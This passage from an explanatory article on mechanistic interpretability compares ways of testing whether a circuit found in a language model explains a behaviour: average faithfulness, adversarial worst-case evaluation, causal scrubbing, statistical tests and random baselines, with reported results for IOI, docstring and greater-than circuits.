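Another weakness is that faithfulness compares averages. If the full model has a margin of 3 on every sentence, a circuit with a margin of 6 on half of them and 0 on the other half gets a perfect score. In practice, differences between types of sentence can be large. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the faithfulness of four circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2 using different wordings of the IOI task. All four scored between −0.47 and −0.12 on sentences where the repeated name comes second in the opening pair, and between −0.02 and 0.20 where it comes first. The circuits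 are poor on both types of sentence, but each one's score differed by at least 0.32 depending on the order of the two names.

### The worst inputs

Adversarial circuit evaluation looks at the worst cases instead of the average. For each task, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 sampled base inputs with each of 1,000 sampled source inputs, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they replaced the signals on all connections outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output to the circuit's. They then looked at the maximum and the high percentiles. Besides IOI, they tested a circuit that completes a phrase with a later year ("greater-than") and one that names the next parameter in a Python function's description ("docstring").

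| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI pair, Sean gives a basketball to somebody after going to a house with Tiffany. The full model continues with "Tiffany", while the circuit continues with "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some nodes outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. They refer to further evidence for this, but their ten worst pairs support it only weakly. Four of the ten use the same sentence about a kiss, and another four are about basketballs. In all ten, the right answer is a name usually given to women and the source sentence contains only names usually given to men, so gender could explain the failures at least as well.

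The docstring failures show more directly that the rest of the model affects the output. Seven of the ten worst pairs share one source input, a function with a parameter called "file", and in all seven the circuit's top answer is "file", so the wrong answer must have come from outside the circuit. In contrast, the greater-than circuit's top answer matches the full model's even in its ten worst pairs.

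These scores depend heavily on the source inputs. When the source sentences had the same place and object as the base, the mean for IOI dropped from 5.15 to 0.59. Rare failures remained, with the worst pair scoring almost 9, more than 15 standard deviations above the new mean.

The same idea works for a single node. For head *H* in the spam classifier, the divergence from the original output is at most 0.15 nats in ordinary pairs, but 0.67 nats in the few pairs where replacing *H* makes the model miss an oddly spelled spam message. The maximum would reveal these pairs, which are too rare to show up even at the 99.9th percentile.

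A sample is not guaranteed to contain the worst input, but percentiles are easier to bound. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent pairs are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, using a value slightly above the sample's 99th percentile. They use a million pairs, but these come from only 1,000 inputs of each kind and are not independent, so the researchers conservatively count them as 1,000 independent pairs. Even a clear failure does not show which non-circuit nodes caused it.

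### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests leave the circuit's nodes free to compute whatever they normally compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a test that also covers the claimed algorithm. It starts from a high-level model and an alignment, and makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true:

1. Choose a base input and start at the network's output.
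2. Consider the nodes that feed into the current node. For each one that belongs to the hypothesis, choose a random input on which the corresponding program step has the same value as on the current input.
3. For all the others, choose one random input and take their activations from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each node that belongs to the hypothesis, using the input just chosen for it, until reaching the network's input.
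5. Average the loss over many base inputs and compare it with the unmodified model's loss.

For example, suppose we claim that a node records only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. If the base input starts with 5, we may replace the node's activation with its activation on an input that starts with 8, because both numbers are greater than 3. If later nodes use the exact number, this replacement can change the answer and show that the claim is wrong.

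Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. On the test's scale, 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. One hypothesis named three heads and described where two of them get their information. It scored 88%. Adding a description of the third head's input lowered the score to 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so the drop shows that some of the added detail was wrong or incomplete.

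The researchers also tested a standard account of induction, the mechanism that continues a repeated sequence, in a two-layer language model. They specified separately where an induction head's queries, keys and values come from. The simple version of the account recovered only 35%, and allowing information to flow along additional paths raised this to 86%. The method can also test a chosen direction by splitting a node's output into the part along that direction and the remainder, then treating the remainder as irrelevant.

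Causal scrubbing detects the hidden influence of *N* in the network above. *N* feeds into both *A* and the output, and step 3 chooses a separate random input for each of these paths, so the two influences no longer cancel. But it misses the leak in the original 3*x* + 2 network, where *B* = *x* and *C* = 2 − *x*. Both feed into the output, so they take their activations from the same random input and still add up to 2. Redwood Research chose to share the input in such cases so that the result would not depend on whether one treats an attention layer as a single node or as several heads. Node effect, a much simpler test, detects this leak.

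A false hypothesis can pass for other reasons. Some nodes, like the heads in GPT-2 small that suppress the predicted name, lower the model's performance on the task being tested. Scrubbing them improves performance, which can offset the damage from leaving out something important. And if two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't show which of them a node detects.

It is unclear how high a score should be. One co-author wrote a few months after publication that it had been a mistake to think they knew what the percentages meant. In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris still called the metric the most reasonable one by a wide margin, but added that few people had built on it, partly because it "makes your explanations look bad". The computation required is another obstacle, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output, and the number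 of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### Statistical tests on six circuits

None of the tests so far penalises a circuit for containing too much. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, include a check for this among three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit performs the task about as well as the full model.
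- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary connections.

To test minimality, they estimate how much the score changes when they remove a connection that does not matter. They add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is irrelevant, remove one of the added connections and record the change. For IOI they do this 10,000 times. They count a connection in the original circuit as unnecessary if they can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that removing it has a larger effect than 90% of these random removals.

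| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reverse a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Both compiled Tracr circuits pass all the tests, which shows that a correct circuit can pass them. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and greater-than, fail all of them. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit without making either less faithful. The failure on independence matters most for the claim that the rest of the model is irrelevant, because it means the components outside the circuits still carry information about the model's performance.

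On the first two tests, a pass is less conclusive than a failure. A circuit passes when the data don't reveal a difference or a relation, which is more likely with fewer inputs. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real difference or relation. The result of the minimality test depends on the random connections used for comparison. In the small docstring model, these have almost no effect, so a connection counts as necessary even if its own effect is tiny. The circuit passes, but a few of its connections can be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

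### Random sets of equal size

Removing any large part of a network does some damage, so the damage from removing a circuit means little without a comparison. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared circuits with random circuits built from paths between the input and the output. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did significantly more harm than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. When they drew the random circuits from the entire model, the docstring circuit no longer passed this test.

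They also found the IOI and greater-than circuits significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's size. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if a task needs 50 particular connections, a random 90% of all connections will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

A random set of connections can be easy to beat. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of equally many connections, and every circuit beat all 100. But they did not require the random connections to form paths, and scattered connections can hardly carry information from the input to the output, so random paths are a harder comparison.

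More importantly, they found that very different circuits can pass. In the largest model, three searches on fresh samples of the same kind of input found circuits that shared only 21% to 27% of their connections. Circuits from one sample still worked almost equally well on another, with accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original across the five models. A connection can therefore lie outside one good circuit and inside another. If a circuit works without a component, the model can do the task without that component under the chosen ablation, but the intact model may still use it.

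### Circuits for other tasks

A circuit may beat random sets because it contains components that every task needs. Li and Subramani tested this by removing each task's circuit and measuring accuracy on all six tasks. Their "specificity gap" is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy lost when the other tasks' circuits are removed. They also measured consistency, the share of a single input's circuit that also appears in the circuits for at least half of the inputs for the same task. The table gives their results for two methods of finding circuits, EAP-IG and RelP.

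| Nodes | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

When the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appear from one input to the next.

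In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these are MLP layers. Replacing the first MLP in GPT-2 small on unrelated tasks would help show whether that layer is also shared across tasks.

Part of this overlap may come from the method used to find the circuits. On a scale from 0 (no common components) to 1 (identical), EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task scored only 0.23. Some components may therefore appear in every circuit because a method tends to select them. Some circuits do contain components specific to one task. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

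Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine necessity and specificity in one score, called "net". They take a circuit's kill on its own task, capped at 1, and subtract its average kill on the other tasks, counting negative values as zero. If removing a circuit destroys its own behaviour, half-destroys one of four others and leaves the other three intact, its net is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. The score depends on the choice of other tasks, and including closely related ones will lower it even if the circuit is correct.

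### Choosing a test for each kind of hidden influence

Researchers no longer have to build all of these checks themselves. The software library presented in *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) runs six kinds of check on a circuit and compares the circuit with matched baselines. But general checks of a circuit don't cover every way a single node can be missed. The table lists ways a non-circuit node can influence the model's output despite low scores on node effect and normalised KL divergence, and the test most likely to reveal each one.

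| How the node matters | Test that would catch it | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| It changes only the probabilities of wrong answers | KL divergence from the model's own output | a tiny shift that reverses a near-tie |
| It matters only on rare inputs | adversarial evaluation, including the maximum | failures on inputs outside the sample |
| Other nodes outvote it, or its small effect adds to theirs | joint interchange of all non-circuit nodes | nodes whose effects cancel, which node effect catches |
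| Its effects along separate connections cancel | replacing one connection at a time, or causal scrubbing | opposing directions within one connection |
| Opposing directions in its output cancel | replacing one direction at a time | directions that nobody thought to test |
| It supplies a constant | zero ablation | whether the network needs the constant or zero merely disrupts later nodes |
| It takes over when a circuit node fails | conditional co-ablation | backups for nodes that the test did not remove |
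| It belongs to another, equally good circuit | repeating the circuit search on new inputs | circuits that the search method never finds |
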